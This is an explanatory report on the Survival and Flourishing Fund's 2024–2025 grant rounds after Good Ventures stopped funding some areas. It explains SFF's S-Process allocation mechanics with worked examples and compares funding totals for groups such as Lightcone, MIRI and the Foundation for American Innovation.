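# The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantmaking after Good Ventures narrowed its funding, 2024–2025

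## What did Good Ventures stop funding in 2024, and why?

Good Ventures is the private foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It gives more than any other philanthropy to AI safety, the field that tries to prevent catastrophes from advanced artificial intelligence, and also funds work on global health, farm animal welfare and pandemics. In a 2026 conversation on the website of Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, Tuna recalled that the couple chose not to hire their own grantmaking staff. Instead, they worked with the charity evaluator GiveWell to build a separate adviser, which became Open Philanthropy. It recommends grants to Good Ventures and other donors, and was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a smaller operation, uses a scoring method called the S-Process to organise grant recommendations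 for donors, chiefly Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Both Open Philanthropy and SFF have supported the rationalist community, the network around the discussion website LessWrong. Its organisations include Lightcone Infrastructure (which runs LessWrong), the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

In June 2024 Good Ventures said it would stop funding a handful of areas, but it never published a list, so it is hard to establish which ones. SFF's next two main grant rounds, in 2024 and 2025, both went over their planned budgets, and the common account is that SFF grew to fill the gap. Checking that account requires first knowing what Good Ventures stopped funding.

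### The announcement

Good Ventures announced in *An update from Good Ventures* that it would stop funding some "sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. No whole program would close, and the foundation planned to keep increasing its giving in its existing focus areas. By default, it would not enter new causes in the near term. It said that rapid expansion had stretched its leaders too thin, because each new cause took time and energy that earlier plans had not allowed for. Good Ventures also said that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision, and that it hoped other donors would fund some of what it was leaving.

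Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, shared the statement on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. (The forum's page on the foundation, EA Forum's *Good Ventures*, dates his post to 14 June.) He added that Open Philanthropy would from then on set a higher bar for any grant likely to draw on Good Ventures' limited attention, so its staff would face tighter constraints outside the abandoned sub-causes too. The 5% figure covers only existing funding, not the grants that staff would otherwise have gone on to propose.

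### Which areas lost funding

Research on the moral status of digital minds (whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally) is the only area that Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, named himself at the time. He gave it as an example of what Good Ventures did not plan to fund, and described it as a possible new focus area that his staff had wanted to explore. Good Ventures was therefore at least partly declining to start funding this research, rather than ending existing support.

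A few months after the announcement, a staff member of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, wrote that Good Ventures had stopped funding work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. Good Ventures had supported much of the group's work on these subjects over the previous 18 months. Another donor, the Navigation Fund, had agreed to sustain the insect work through 2026, but the rest had no secure funding. The staff member also thought, more speculatively, that Rethink Priorities had lost significant funding for research on digital minds. In comments on the forum, Moskovitz gave insect welfare as an example of an area where he lacked conviction.

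Good Ventures' withdrawal from funding the rationalist community is well documented. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, said that Open Philanthropy could no longer recommend grants to his organisation even though it works on AI safety. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker who had handled several of Lightcone's grants confirmed the substance of this, saying that Open Philanthropy never decided whether to continue funding Lightcone because Good Ventures had left the area. The grantmaker also thought LessWrong had been strongly positive for AI safety, which is some evidence that the funding did not end because staff thought poorly of Lightcone.

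It is less clear how much right-of-center AI policy work Good Ventures stopped funding. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Open Philanthropy's AI governance work, acknowledged that Good Ventures had said it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center advocacy. He called the boundary fuzzy and rejected Habryka's stronger claim that it ruled out policy work even slightly to the right. Good Ventures still funded groups that regularly deal with Republicans, and Muehlhauser said other donors had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for conservative work. He thought good proposals were scarcer than money. Habryka doubted this and thought Open Philanthropy did not know most of the people who could do such work.

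The fullest list comes from Benjamin Todd, who served as a Recommender (one of the people SFF appoints to evaluate applications) in its 2024 round. In December 2024 Todd, in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, named four categories that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding:

- many of the think tanks that lean Republican, the Foundation for American Innovation among them
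- what he called "post-alignment" causes, for example the sentience of digital minds or rules to govern explosive economic growth
- the rationality community, in which he counted LessWrong, Lightcone, CFAR, MIRI and the summer program SPARC
- outreach to high-school students, such as the organisation Non-Trivial

Todd warned that the categories were his own and that he did not speak for SFF or Tallinn. His list covers only AI safety and related areas, so it omits the animal causes. He is the only source for high-school outreach and explosive growth, so those two entries deserve less confidence than the others. So does gene editing, which only one forum commenter listed among the areas Good Ventures stopped funding.

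Todd's second list covers work that Good Ventures was not funding, or not funding fully, for reasons mostly unrelated to the events of June 2024. Many think tanks outside the United States do not want to appear influenced by an American organisation. Foundations cannot contribute to political campaigns. Technical safety non-profits did get money, though Todd suspected too little, partly because Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire people to assess them. Some organisations, including most of those in agent foundations (the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems reason), did not meet Open Philanthropy's standard on merit. Nuclear security was never an official cause area. A group on this second list may well have been short of money in late 2024, but Good Ventures had not recently dropped it, so a grant to it from SFF is not evidence that SFF was replacing Good Ventures.

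### How 5% could be most of a group's income

Open Philanthropy's totals give a rough idea of the sums. In *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Berger (2026) reported that the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025, an increase of more than 50%, which puts 2024 at about $650 million. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) reported that donors other than Good Ventures supplied about 15% of the 2024 total. That leaves around $550 million from Good Ventures, and 5% of it is about $28 million a year. This is an upper limit, and it covers every cause the foundation supports, including animals. For comparison, Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety team spent roughly $25 million on better benchmarks for AI agents alone.

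A cut that was small for Good Ventures could be large for a recipient. In 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $4.5 million over two years to Lightcone, or $2.25 million a year. That is about 0.4% of what Good Ventures gave in 2024, so it could have dropped a dozen organisations with grants of that size and stayed within its 5%. When Habryka appealed to the public in November 2024, in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, he needed about $3 million for the next twelve months and blamed a "shifting funding landscape". A grant at the 2022 annual rate would have covered three quarters of that.

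The Lightcone grants also show that the withdrawal started before the announcement. In 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended a further $2.96 million over two years. Most of it was for LessWrong and exploratory projects, but $370,000 was an "exit grant" for everything else Lightcone did. Habryka remembered hearing about 14 months before June 2024 that Open Philanthropy had no interest in his projects outside LessWrong. At least one organisation on Todd's list had therefore lost part of its support a year before the announcement, which makes June 2024 a slightly artificial starting point for measuring anyone's response.

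### The argument over reasons

Moskovitz argued at length with critics in the comments under Berger's post and later deleted his account. *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), a podcast episode with Habryka that Timothy Telleen-Lawton co-hosted, notes that the thread now shows his comments as anonymous, mixed in with those of other anonymous people. Much of what he wrote is identifiable from a copy of his profile page and from replies that quote him by name.

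Moskovitz said that nearly every cause took some of his energy, which he considered finite, and that causes he was unsure of took more. Insect welfare did not cost much money, but he had thought about it for a long time without becoming convinced that it should come ahead of chickens, cows or pigs, and the number of small areas like it kept growing. By contrast, he believed in his national political giving even though it made him anxious about retribution, so trouble alone was not enough to get an area cut. In another comment, he said the cuts fell where his conviction was low and the potential for pain was greatest.

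Moskovitz had a separate objection to the rationalists, which concerned their norm of "decoupling", or judging an idea apart from the person who holds it and from its unpleasant associations. He thought this made room for fringe opinions, even at events and on sites that rationalists did not run. He could not set other people's norms, he thought, but he could decide whether to "fuel" them. He wanted "agency over our grants", and he was tired of finding out that he had paid for a platform for somebody he loathed. He did not think better screening would solve the problem. He wrote that he had first tried to cut selectively, but had found that he could not predict well enough how a grant would turn out from his impression of it when it was made. He could not know everyone in the community, and he had disagreed with too many outcomes to trust the community or Open Philanthropy's judgement by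 default. He would rather forgo some value than remain responsible for outcomes he disagreed with.

Habryka disputed that this was a narrowing of focus. Going by an email he had received and what he had heard from others, he called the policy a blacklist of particular methods, associations and conclusions, applied to people pursuing the same goals as Good Ventures. Researchers on digital minds, for instance, had mostly come to the subject by thinking about AI risk, he said. He asked that Lightcone be judged on its effect on that risk, by Open Philanthropy if Moskovitz lacked the time. He also thought the policy would backfire, because the odd, intellectually open projects that Good Ventures was dropping were what had attracted other large donors. He named Tallinn, the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin, and Jed McCaleb, who funds the Navigation Fund.

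Habryka had an obvious stake in the matter and said he thought Good Ventures' giving as a whole did harm. But Moskovitz largely conceded that the exclusion was broad, writing that "broad strokes" had been necessary in practice. Habryka called that summary reasonable and said the announcement should have been clearer about it. In response to Habryka's interpretation of how Open Philanthropy's staff felt, Moskovitz also acknowledged that his decisions had had an unintended chilling effect.

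Moskovitz and Habryka disagreed more about motive. Moskovitz complained that people kept reducing his reasons to public relations, when his attention, political influence and capacity for stress were also limited. In April 2025, Habryka still attributed the change mainly to reputation. In the podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, he said Moskovitz had grown more concerned about his reputation between mid-2023 and early 2024. He argued that a project now had to be *obviously* low-risk, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts acknowledged that the episode was one-sided; Open Philanthropy declined to record its own but sent a written response. Moskovitz's comments, especially the insect example, do support a broader motive than reputation, but his objection to being held responsible for whom his grantees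 invite to speak is close to a reputational concern.

Neither man offered more than intuition about the other donors. Moskovitz doubted that Tallinn, Buterin and McCaleb would have stayed away without Open Philanthropy's earlier grants. But both men took for granted that Tallinn already cared about this kind of work. This matters for the common account of SFF because Tallinn's interest in the rationalists did not depend on Good Ventures leaving.

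### The partial reversal

On 1 October 2025 Berger reported that Good Ventures was again open to supporting work on digital minds that Open Philanthropy recommended. For the time being, it would also consider case by case a wider range of proposals in right-of-center AI policy and in a couple of smaller areas, such as macrostrategy (research on the largest questions about humanity's long-term future). Berger did not think this was a huge change in practice, because Open Philanthropy by then had more donors it could take such proposals to. Two weeks later Open Philanthropy renamed its AI program "Navigating Transformative AI". Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) said the new name better fit the program's full scope, though the vast majority of the work it funded still aimed to prevent catastrophe.

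Berger had left open whether there would be a public call for applications on digital minds. Longview, another adviser to donors, issued one in 2026. Its *Request for Proposals* offered project grants and fellowships for work on the possible consciousness and moral status of AI systems, with a deadline of 24 July.

Berger's update did not mention the rationalist community, wild animals or invertebrates, though its phrase "a couple other smaller areas" could include them. Good Ventures was not short of money to fund these areas. In March 2026 Berger said the foundation was eager to speed up its giving. Later that year Coefficient Giving, in partnership with Good Ventures, raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's global health recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion.

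## How does SFF turn one donor's money into grants?

SFF's method depends on a donor trusting other people's judgement, and Moskovitz gave up on several areas partly because he would not do that by default. Tallinn was the only Funder (the donor whose money a round allocates) in the main 2024 and 2025 rounds. In each, he gave twelve Recommenders control of parts of his budget, and they did not have to agree with one another. The "S" in S-Process stands for "simulation". According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the Recommenders and the Funder enter numbers, and software uses them to simulate many ways of delegating the money.

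### Getting into a round

Applicants use one form to apply for both the next grant round and a Speculation Grant, a faster grant that SFF can make before the round ends. Volunteers called "Speculators" decide on these faster grants. Tallinn or an SFF adviser picks the Speculators, and Tallinn provides the money. Each Speculator can approve a grant without the others' consent, sometimes within a week. The program began in 2022 with about 20 Speculators and a combined budget of $4 million, according to SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. By February 2025, it had about 40 Speculators and roughly $20 million, according to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*.

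A Speculation Grant works like an advance. If a group receives $50,000 early and its recommendation in the round is $120,000, SFF sends it the remaining $70,000. If the recommendation is less than the advance, the group keeps the advance and gets nothing more. In 2025, for example, the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute kept its $235,000 Speculation Grant even though its recommendation was $85,000.

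Speculators have a reason to predict what the Recommenders will like, because each Speculator's budget grows or shrinks depending on how the Recommenders value their grants. In SFF's own example, Alice starts with $200,000 and grants $50,000 to one group. The Recommenders later value that grant at $33,000, measured against the best dollar in the round. Tallinn decides how much to put back into the scheme, in this example three times the total value of all the grants, so Alice gets $99,000 and finishes with $249,000. She may also fund things that the Recommenders probably won't value, but she would then have a smaller budget later.

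Speculation Grants became the main route into the round in 2024, when SFF first required every applicant to request one (*SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, 2024). Only groups that received one were guaranteed a place in the round, though recommenders could still pick up others. SFF now calls this "whitelisting" and says it is rare, as over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a Speculation Grant. Recommenders must at least skim every application that has one, but they need not evaluate them all.

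### From numbers to dollars

SFF and the Funder draw up a list of candidates and invite people to serve as Recommenders for one round. Tallinn also issues guidance on his philanthropic priorities, but it leaves the Recommenders a lot of discretion. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who was a Recommender in the second 2021 round, recalled that the goal was long-term survival and flourishing as the funders would understand it, and that this was open to interpretation.

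For each application, a Recommender enters a marginal utility function, which gives the value of each additional dollar given to the applicant. In 2021, the function had three settings: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would have no value, and the shape of the curve between them. Recommenders could also put a value on holding money back for a later round. They then met several times to discuss the applications, using the software to see where they disagreed most, and revised their numbers until the last meeting.

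This simplified example shows how these numbers produce grants, using invented groups and amounts in thousands of dollars. Recommender A values group X at 10 − x/20, where x is what X has received so far, and group Y at 5 − y/20, but sees no value in group Z. Recommender B sees no value in X, and values Y at 4 − y/20 and Z at 9 − z/20. No value falls below zero, and each Recommender has 150 to give. A gives the first 100 to X, which lowers X's value from 10 to 5. X and Y are then worth the same to A, so A splits the last 50 evenly between them. B does the same with Z and Y.

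| How the 300 is allocated | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B spend 150 each | 125 | 50 | 125 |
| A spends 200 and B spends 100 | 150 | 50 | 100 |
| One budget of 300, using the average of A's and B's values | 132 | 56 | 112 |

X and Z get the most, 150 each, although each has a Recommender who thinks it is worth nothing. Y, the only group that both Recommenders like, gets the least. SFF intends this result because it would rather fund groups that at least one Recommender is excited about than groups that everybody likes.

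The actual software may favour enthusiasts even more. According to Mowshowitz, in 2021 it simulated the Recommenders taking turns to give $1,000 to whichever group each valued most at that point. If A and B took turns and counted each other's gifts, Y would get only 33, and X and Z would get 133 each, because neither Recommender would pay for what the other had already covered.

Tallinn decides how much money each Recommender controls. For each one, he enters a function that gives the value of deferring to that person on each additional dollar, and the software divides his budget accordingly. If he gives A twice as much as B, X gains 25 and Z loses 25, as the table's middle row shows. In 2021, the Recommender with the most money directed about twice as much as the one with the least.

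SFF can also rerun the simulation with a bigger budget. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), it listed who would have received more if Tallinn had added $5 million or $15 million. His functions covered only the first $5 million, so SFF extrapolated for the rest.

Tallinn can adjust the software's amounts at the end, and he can also make grants that the process did not endorse. SFF announces the final amounts without listing his changes, so outsiders cannot tell how much a particular grant reflects his own view.

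### What changed in 2024 and 2025

Before 2024 a round had a single panel. SFF kept that format as the Main Track, with six Recommenders, and added two tracks with three Recommenders each. The Freedom Track is for work on free speech, privacy and other liberties, and on the right of territories to govern themselves. The Fairness Track is for work on monopolies in AI, discrimination, and access to AI for most of the world's people. SFF argued that each value tends to be championed by one side of politics, which makes it hard to represent by bipartisan consensus, but denied that the tracks were meant to support the left or the right in general. The S-Process had never required consensus, so in practice the new tracks guaranteed seats and money to people who cared about each value.

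All twelve Recommenders could fund any eligible application, regardless of track. In 2025 they funded applications outside their own tracks so often that SFF called the distinctions less meaningful. For example, the Freedom Track's Recommenders directed about $14 million that year, while applications that targeted only freedom received about $1.1 million.

The Synthetic Mean Recommender, also new in 2024, is a simulated thirteenth member whose valuations are the average of everyone else's. In the last row of the table, this averaging gives Y 56 instead of 50. In a larger panel, the effect can be much greater for an organization that many members like moderately. FAR AI, which does technical safety research, received a recommendation of $919,000 in 2025, of which $676,000 came from the synthetic mean.

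A plain average gives more influence to Recommenders who assign larger values, a problem that separate budgets avoid. If A multiplied every value by ten, A would still divide 150 in the same way, but A's views would far outweigh B's in the average. In 2025 SFF said it weighted the average to give each Recommender equal influence. The synthetic mean directed only about a tenth of the money in both years, so individual enthusiasm still counted for far more than broad approval.

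Some of SFF's grants bypass these steps. In 2024 it set up an Initiative Committee, which makes grants without receiving or requiring applications, according to *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. SFF told people who wanted to propose a grant that the S-Process, combined with Speculation Grants, was probably still the most efficient route.

SFF introduced Matching Pledges in 2025, partly to encourage other donors. Tallinn pays these pledges only as the recipient raises money elsewhere. Applicants could request some or all of their funding this way, choosing a deadline and a rate from 25 cents to $4 of Tallinn's money for each outside dollar. They could also ask for a certain amount as an ordinary grant first.

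Accepting a pledge also raised an applicant's evaluation, as SFF explains in *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*. The software first allocates the money without matching. It then compares the value of each group's grant alone with its expected value including the outside donations, allowing for the chance that the group will not claim the whole pledge. The ratio of these two values is the group's "leverage multiplier". The software multiplies every Recommender's values for that group by this number, then allocates the money again.

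Suppose X, from the example above, asks for its 125 as a one-to-one pledge and is certain to claim all of it. If we add up the value A places on each thousand, 125 is worth about 859. The matched total of 250 is worth 1,000, since X has no use for anything beyond 200. The multiplier is 1,000 divided by 859, or about 1.16. In the second allocation, A gives X 131 and takes the extra 6 from Y. X gets slightly more, but most of it now depends on fundraising. A lower matching rate usually gives a larger boost because it brings in more outside money for each of Tallinn's dollars, but it also makes the pledge harder to claim in full.

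### Mowshowitz's criticisms

Mowshowitz praised the other Recommenders in 2021 but thought the process gave applicants bad incentives, including an incentive to ask for lots of money. By default, the value of each additional dollar fell in a straight line from the first dollar to the last useful one, so a group that could credibly spend more looked better at every point in between. If X persuades A that it could use 400 instead of 200, A's valuation of X becomes 10 − x/40. X's first dollar does no more good than before, but A now gives X all 150 and Y nothing.

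SFF's later rules don't clearly remove this incentive, and Matching Pledges could strengthen it. With room for 400, X's multiplier on a one-to-one pledge would be about 1.54 instead of 1.16, because A would see a use for all of the outside money. But X would still have to find donors willing to give that money.

Mowshowitz also thought it helped to be "legible", meaning to have a familiar kind of project with an easily recognised story about its impact. Recommenders had little time, so they relied on impressions they already had, and some groups received six- or seven-figure grants after remarkably little research. He attributed this partly to an excess of money. Even together, the Recommenders had not quite found enough worthwhile uses for the whole budget, so an applicant mostly had to seem better than nothing.

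By 2025 money was scarcer relative to the applications. When SFF simulated an extra $15 million, it could list uses for more than $14 million, even after leaving out small amounts. Time was still short too, judging by the rule about skimming. Mowshowitz had wanted somebody to investigate every applicant before the Recommenders started, and Speculators do some of this work. But the Speculators' budgets depend on what the Recommenders will value, which again favours projects with obvious merits. The new tracks, and the separate rounds SFF added in 2026 for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, widened the range of stories that Recommenders might recognise.

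Mowshowitz's complaint about insiders is harder to dismiss. People with connections were more likely to know about SFF and what it wanted, and more likely to have a Recommender who already trusted them. Since 2024 an applicant has usually needed the approval of one of about 40 people chosen by Tallinn or an adviser. Those who have made their names public include Mowshowitz, Habryka, and MIRI's Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

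In its first year, the Fairness Track also funded organizations outside this group. *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists no Speculation Grant for nine of the 80 recipients. Eight of those nine, including labs at Brown University and the University of Rhode Island, received over 80% of the Fairness Track's money. The Recommenders who funded them may already have known some of them, since Recommenders can invite groups to apply. In 2025, SFF listed six recipients without a Speculation Grant, and the Fairness Track funded only one of them, with $5,000. By then, two of the track's three Recommenders were also Speculators and could approve Speculation Grants directly.

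Mowshowitz also worried that one enthusiast could fund something the rest of the panel thought harmful. He suggested letting Recommenders enter negative values. In 2021, each Recommender could at first keep a grant off the public list, but they unanimously gave up this veto because not using it would look like endorsing the grant. SFF now lets Recommenders publicly disendorse a grant, but this does not block it. Ovelle Bio, a company, was recommended for $667,000 in 2025 over the public objections of at least two Recommenders.

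### Conflicts of interest

In 2021, Recommenders declared their conflicts of interest after looking through the applications, and the panel voted on those conflicts. A Recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the group but otherwise stayed out of the discussion and could not fund it. Mowshowitz had to recuse himself from Lightcone's application, which he believed cost it a decent amount of money. He thought recusal generally mattered less than one might expect, though, because a group only needs another Recommender to be keen. If a Speculator also serves as a Recommender, SFF excludes that person's valuations when it scores their Speculation Grants.

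Mowshowitz returned as a Freedom Track Recommender in 2024. That year the Balsa Policy Institute, which he founded, received a $33,000 recommendation, all from the Freedom Track. The track's other two Recommenders were Nell Watson and one who stayed anonymous.

In 2025 Soares, MIRI's president, and Malo Bourgon, its chief executive, both served on the Main Track. The recommended funding for MIRI was about $1.6 million, with only $46,000 from the Main Track and $1,561,000 from the Freedom Track. Of the total, $1,392,000 was a Matching Pledge, which MIRI could collect in full only by raising the same amount from other donors.

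Both results are consistent with the 2021 rule, and SFF's announcements give no sign that anyone broke it. They are not enough to confirm that everyone followed it, because they break grants down by track, not by person, and do not list recusals. Recusal would also not remove the advantage Mowshowitz described, since the other Recommenders may know and trust a colleague's organisation without having a conflict to declare.

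## How much did SFF's giving grow, and did it reach the groups that had lost funding?

Total giving across everything SFF organised fell in 2025, although its main round grew from $19.86 million in 2024 to $34.92 million in 2025. Both main rounds exceeded SFF's estimates, which were $5–15 million for the first and $10–20 million for the second. The common account is based on the main round's growth, but that round made up a much smaller share of SFF's giving in 2024 than in 2025.

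### Three years of totals

SFF held two rounds in 2023, which it reported as $21 million and $21.29 million. The second total included $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate process that ran at the same time with different Recommenders. SFF included this money at the request of Tallinn, Lightspeed's largest Funder. SFF's own Recommenders accounted for only $9.16 million (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The remaining $2.51 million had already been paid out, mostly through Speculation Grants, beyond what the Recommenders later endorsed.

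In 2024 SFF held one main round but also gave money in two other ways. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) announced $4.1 million for chip mechanisms that could verify whether AI developers are keeping to an agreement. Tallinn supplied $2.7 million of this, and the rest came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and Blake Borgeson. SFF's Initiative Committee made 28 grants for 2024, totaling $16.6 million. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* page, Tallinn and two SFF advisers discuss possible grants with two to five anonymous voters, who approve or reject them. SFF lists no committee grants for 2025 and no second round that year.

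| $ million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rounds, without Lightspeed | 32.7 | 19.9 | 34.9 |
| Hardware round | – | 4.1 | – |
| Initiative Committee | – | 16.6 | – |
| **Total** | **32.7** | **40.6** | **34.9** |
| Total with Lightspeed | 42.3 | 40.6 | 34.9 |
| Total without Matching Pledges | 32.7 | 40.6 | 25.2 |

From 2024 to 2025, the main round grew by 76% while the total fell by 14%. Both figures count $9.7 million of conditional Matching Pledges in full. Without the pledges, the main round grew by 27% and the total fell by 38%.

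SFF's response to Good Ventures is better measured against 2023 than 2024, because 2023 was the last full year before the announcement. Excluding Lightspeed, SFF gave about $8 million more in 2024 than in 2023, and about $2 million more in 2025. Good Ventures' cut could have been as large as $28 million a year. Measuring how much Tallinn gave requires including Lightspeed, and that total fell in both years.

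SFF's largest recent increase also came too early to be a response to the announcement. Its rounds distributed about $18 million in 2022 and more than $14 million above that in 2023, even excluding Lightspeed.

### Lightcone

Lightcone's total support from SFF fell from $2.43 million in 2024 to $1.31 million in 2025, even though its main-round recommendation rose from $513,500 to $1,311,000. The 2024 total also included $1,720,000 in general support and $200,000 to prototype chip hardware, both from the Initiative Committee.

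About half of the 2025 money was conditional too. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) announced a $500,000 Matching Pledge for Lightcone, but its full list of grants marks $650,000 as matching. The $150,000 difference equals Lightcone's Speculation Grant, and SFF made some Speculation Grants as pledges that year. The remaining $661,000 was unconditional.

The 2024 figure is the best evidence for the common account. Excluding the hardware money, Lightcone got $2.23 million from SFF that year, almost the same as the $2.25 million a year that Open Philanthropy had recommended in 2022. But SFF dates the committee's grants only by year, so Tallinn may have made the largest one before Good Ventures' announcement. He was also already supporting Lightcone, for which SFF's second round of 2023 recommended $410,000.

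This money did not end Lightcone's shortage either. Habryka was still looking for about $3 million in November 2024. Both Good Ventures' withdrawal and Lightcone's settlement with the estate of FTX, the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, contributed to the shortage.

However, SFF's Recommenders did not favor giving Lightcone much more of Tallinn's money. SFF simulated adding $10 million to the 2024 budget and, in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024), listed every applicant that would have gained at least $100,000 or at least 10% of its request. Lightcone was not on the list. The Recommenders may have taken the committee's grant into account, or expected other donors to respond to the appeal.

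The 2025 pledge explicitly depended on other donors. Lightcone chose the lowest matching rate, 25 cents for each outside dollar, so it had to raise $2 million by the end of March 2026 to collect the full $500,000. Choosing a low rate strengthens an application, and an organisation already planning a large public fundraiser gives up little by doing so.

### Other groups that had lost funding

MIRI's recommendation grew about thirtyfold, from $54,000 to $1,607,000. In its full list, SFF marks all of the 2025 amount as matching, including the $215,000 that MIRI had received as a Speculation Grant, so none of it was unconditional. However, MIRI's one-to-one matching rate was easier to meet than Lightcone's.

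The Foundation for American Innovation, the Republican-leaning think tank on Todd's list, did better. SFF's recommendation for it rose from $518,000 to $777,000, with no matching requirement in either year. SFF had recommended $189,000 for it in the second 2023 round, so this growth had started before the announcement.

| | 2024, all channels | 2025, unconditional | 2025, matching |
|---|---|---|---|
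| Lightcone | $2,433,500 | $661,000 | $650,000 |
| MIRI | $54,000 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| Foundation for American Innovation | $518,000 | $777,000 | $0 |
| Total | $3,005,500 | $1,438,000 | $2,257,000 |

SFF offered these three groups more in 2025 than in 2024, but the part they could rely on fell by half.

Other organisations on Todd's list got little or nothing. CFAR received no grant for its own work in either main round, though it handled some of the money meant for Lightcone. Non-Trivial, the high-school program, also received no grant in either round. In SFF's 2025 simulation, it would have received $20,000 if Tallinn had added $5 million and $90,000 if he had added $15 million. At least one Recommender thought it worth funding, but not ahead of the groups that received grants.

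Work on digital minds did no better. The Sentience Institute, which studies the moral consideration of animals and AI systems, would have received $30,000 in 2024 only if the budget had been $10 million larger. Rethink Priorities received $99,000 that year and $194,000 in 2025. The 2025 money was for its AI strategy team and its Worldview Investigation Team. The Worldview Investigation Team is more likely to work on digital minds, but SFF describes both grants only as general support.

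SFF did not replace the lost funding for wild animals and farmed invertebrates. Neither of its main rounds included a grant specifically for those causes. The closest was $83,000 in 2025, including $63,000 in matching funds, for Compassion in Machine Learning, which works on how AI models treat animals. SFF planned separate rounds for 2026, including one on animal welfare, and said they were for work that might not have found support in its earlier rounds.

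### Where the rest of the money went

Lightcone, MIRI and the Foundation for American Innovation together received 6% of the money recommended in the 2024 main round and 11% in 2025. They accounted for about a sixth of the growth between the two rounds. Excluding Matching Pledges, the three groups' share was 6% in both years.

This may be too narrow a view of who lost funding, since several other projects receive their money through Lightcone or MIRI. In 2025, for example, AI Lab Watch received $371,000 and the researcher John Wentworth received $258,000. With all such projects included, the affected groups received 7% of the 2024 round and 16% of the 2025 round, and they account for just over a quarter of the growth. But some of these projects do agent foundations research, which Open Philanthropy had mostly declined on merit, so Good Ventures might not have funded them anyway.

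On either definition, most of the growth went elsewhere. The largest recommendation in 2025 was $2,035,000 for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The AI Policy Institute received $1,635,000. SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, received $1,500,000, and the RAND Corporation's technology and security centre received $1,022,000. None of these groups fits clearly into an area that Good Ventures had dropped.

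The same is true of the largest grants in 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $2.77 million for the Center for AI Safety and its lobbying arm, and the Initiative Committee gave them another $2.3 million, bringing their total to about twice what Lightcone received. The committee's largest single grant was $4 million to Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal.

According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, 86% of SFF's 2025 money went to AI and 7%, about $2.5 million, went to biosecurity. The rest went to causes including fertility, longevity, forecasting and mathematics. Biosecurity is a useful comparison because Good Ventures still funded work on pandemics. SecureDNA and its sister organisation SecureBio together received $382,000 in 2024 and $2,254,000 in 2025, an increase of nearly $1.9 million. The three displaced groups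 gained $2.6 million in the same rounds, most of it conditional.

### Why the rounds went over their estimates

SFF often exceeded its estimates before Good Ventures narrowed its funding. Both 2020 rounds did, and the first 2023 round distributed $21 million against an estimate of $10 million. That was a larger overshoot in proportional terms than in 2024, when the round finished 32% above the top of its range, or in 2025, when it finished 75% above. No main round has come in below its range. Matching pledges account for about two thirds of the 2025 excess. Without them, that round would have been about $5 million over the top of its range, much like the 2024 round.

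Good Ventures' withdrawal could still have raised SFF's totals, either because more groups applied or because they needed more money. The second explanation fits SFF's results better, since the number of recipients rose only from 80 to 88 while the average recommendation rose from about $240,000 to $390,000. Only a few of the largest grants went to groups that Good Ventures had dropped.

Another possible explanation is that applicants as a whole had improved, or could at least use more money. The simulations of larger budgets support this. With an extra $10 million in 2024, SFF could list more than $8 million of additional grants, even leaving out the small ones. With an extra $15 million in 2025, it would have given $1.21 million more to METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, $950,000 more to SecureBio and $840,000 more to the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. Lightcone, MIRI and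 the Foundation for American Innovation would have received at most $430,000 between them, less than 3% of the extra money. The Recommenders still saw plenty of good uses for money, but few at the best-known groups that had lost funding.

A supply of good applications does not by itself make a round larger, though, because Tallinn sets the Recommenders' budgets. The results by track suggest that his choices mattered a great deal:

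| $ million | 2024 estimate | 2024 result | 2025 estimate | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 3–10 | 11.78 | 6–12 | 14.97 |
| Freedom Track | 1–3 | 3.29 | 2–4 | 13.99 |
| Fairness Track | 1–3 | 2.26 | 2–4 | 1.80 |
| Synthetic mean | – | 1.69 | – | 3.58 |

The Freedom Track accounts for 70% of the growth in recommendations. In 2025 its three Recommenders, who included Mowshowitz, directed almost as much money as the Main Track's six. They could do this only because Tallinn valued deferring to at least some of them far more than SFF had expected. The Fairness Track shrank and finished below its estimate, whereas all three tracks should have grown if Tallinn had simply wanted to fund the best applications from a stronger pool.

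Tallinn had already shown his regard for Mowshowitz in 2024, when the Initiative Committee gave Mowshowitz an unconditional $200,000 gift. But SFF does not publish amounts for individual Recommenders, so it is unclear which of the three Tallinn trusted with the most money.

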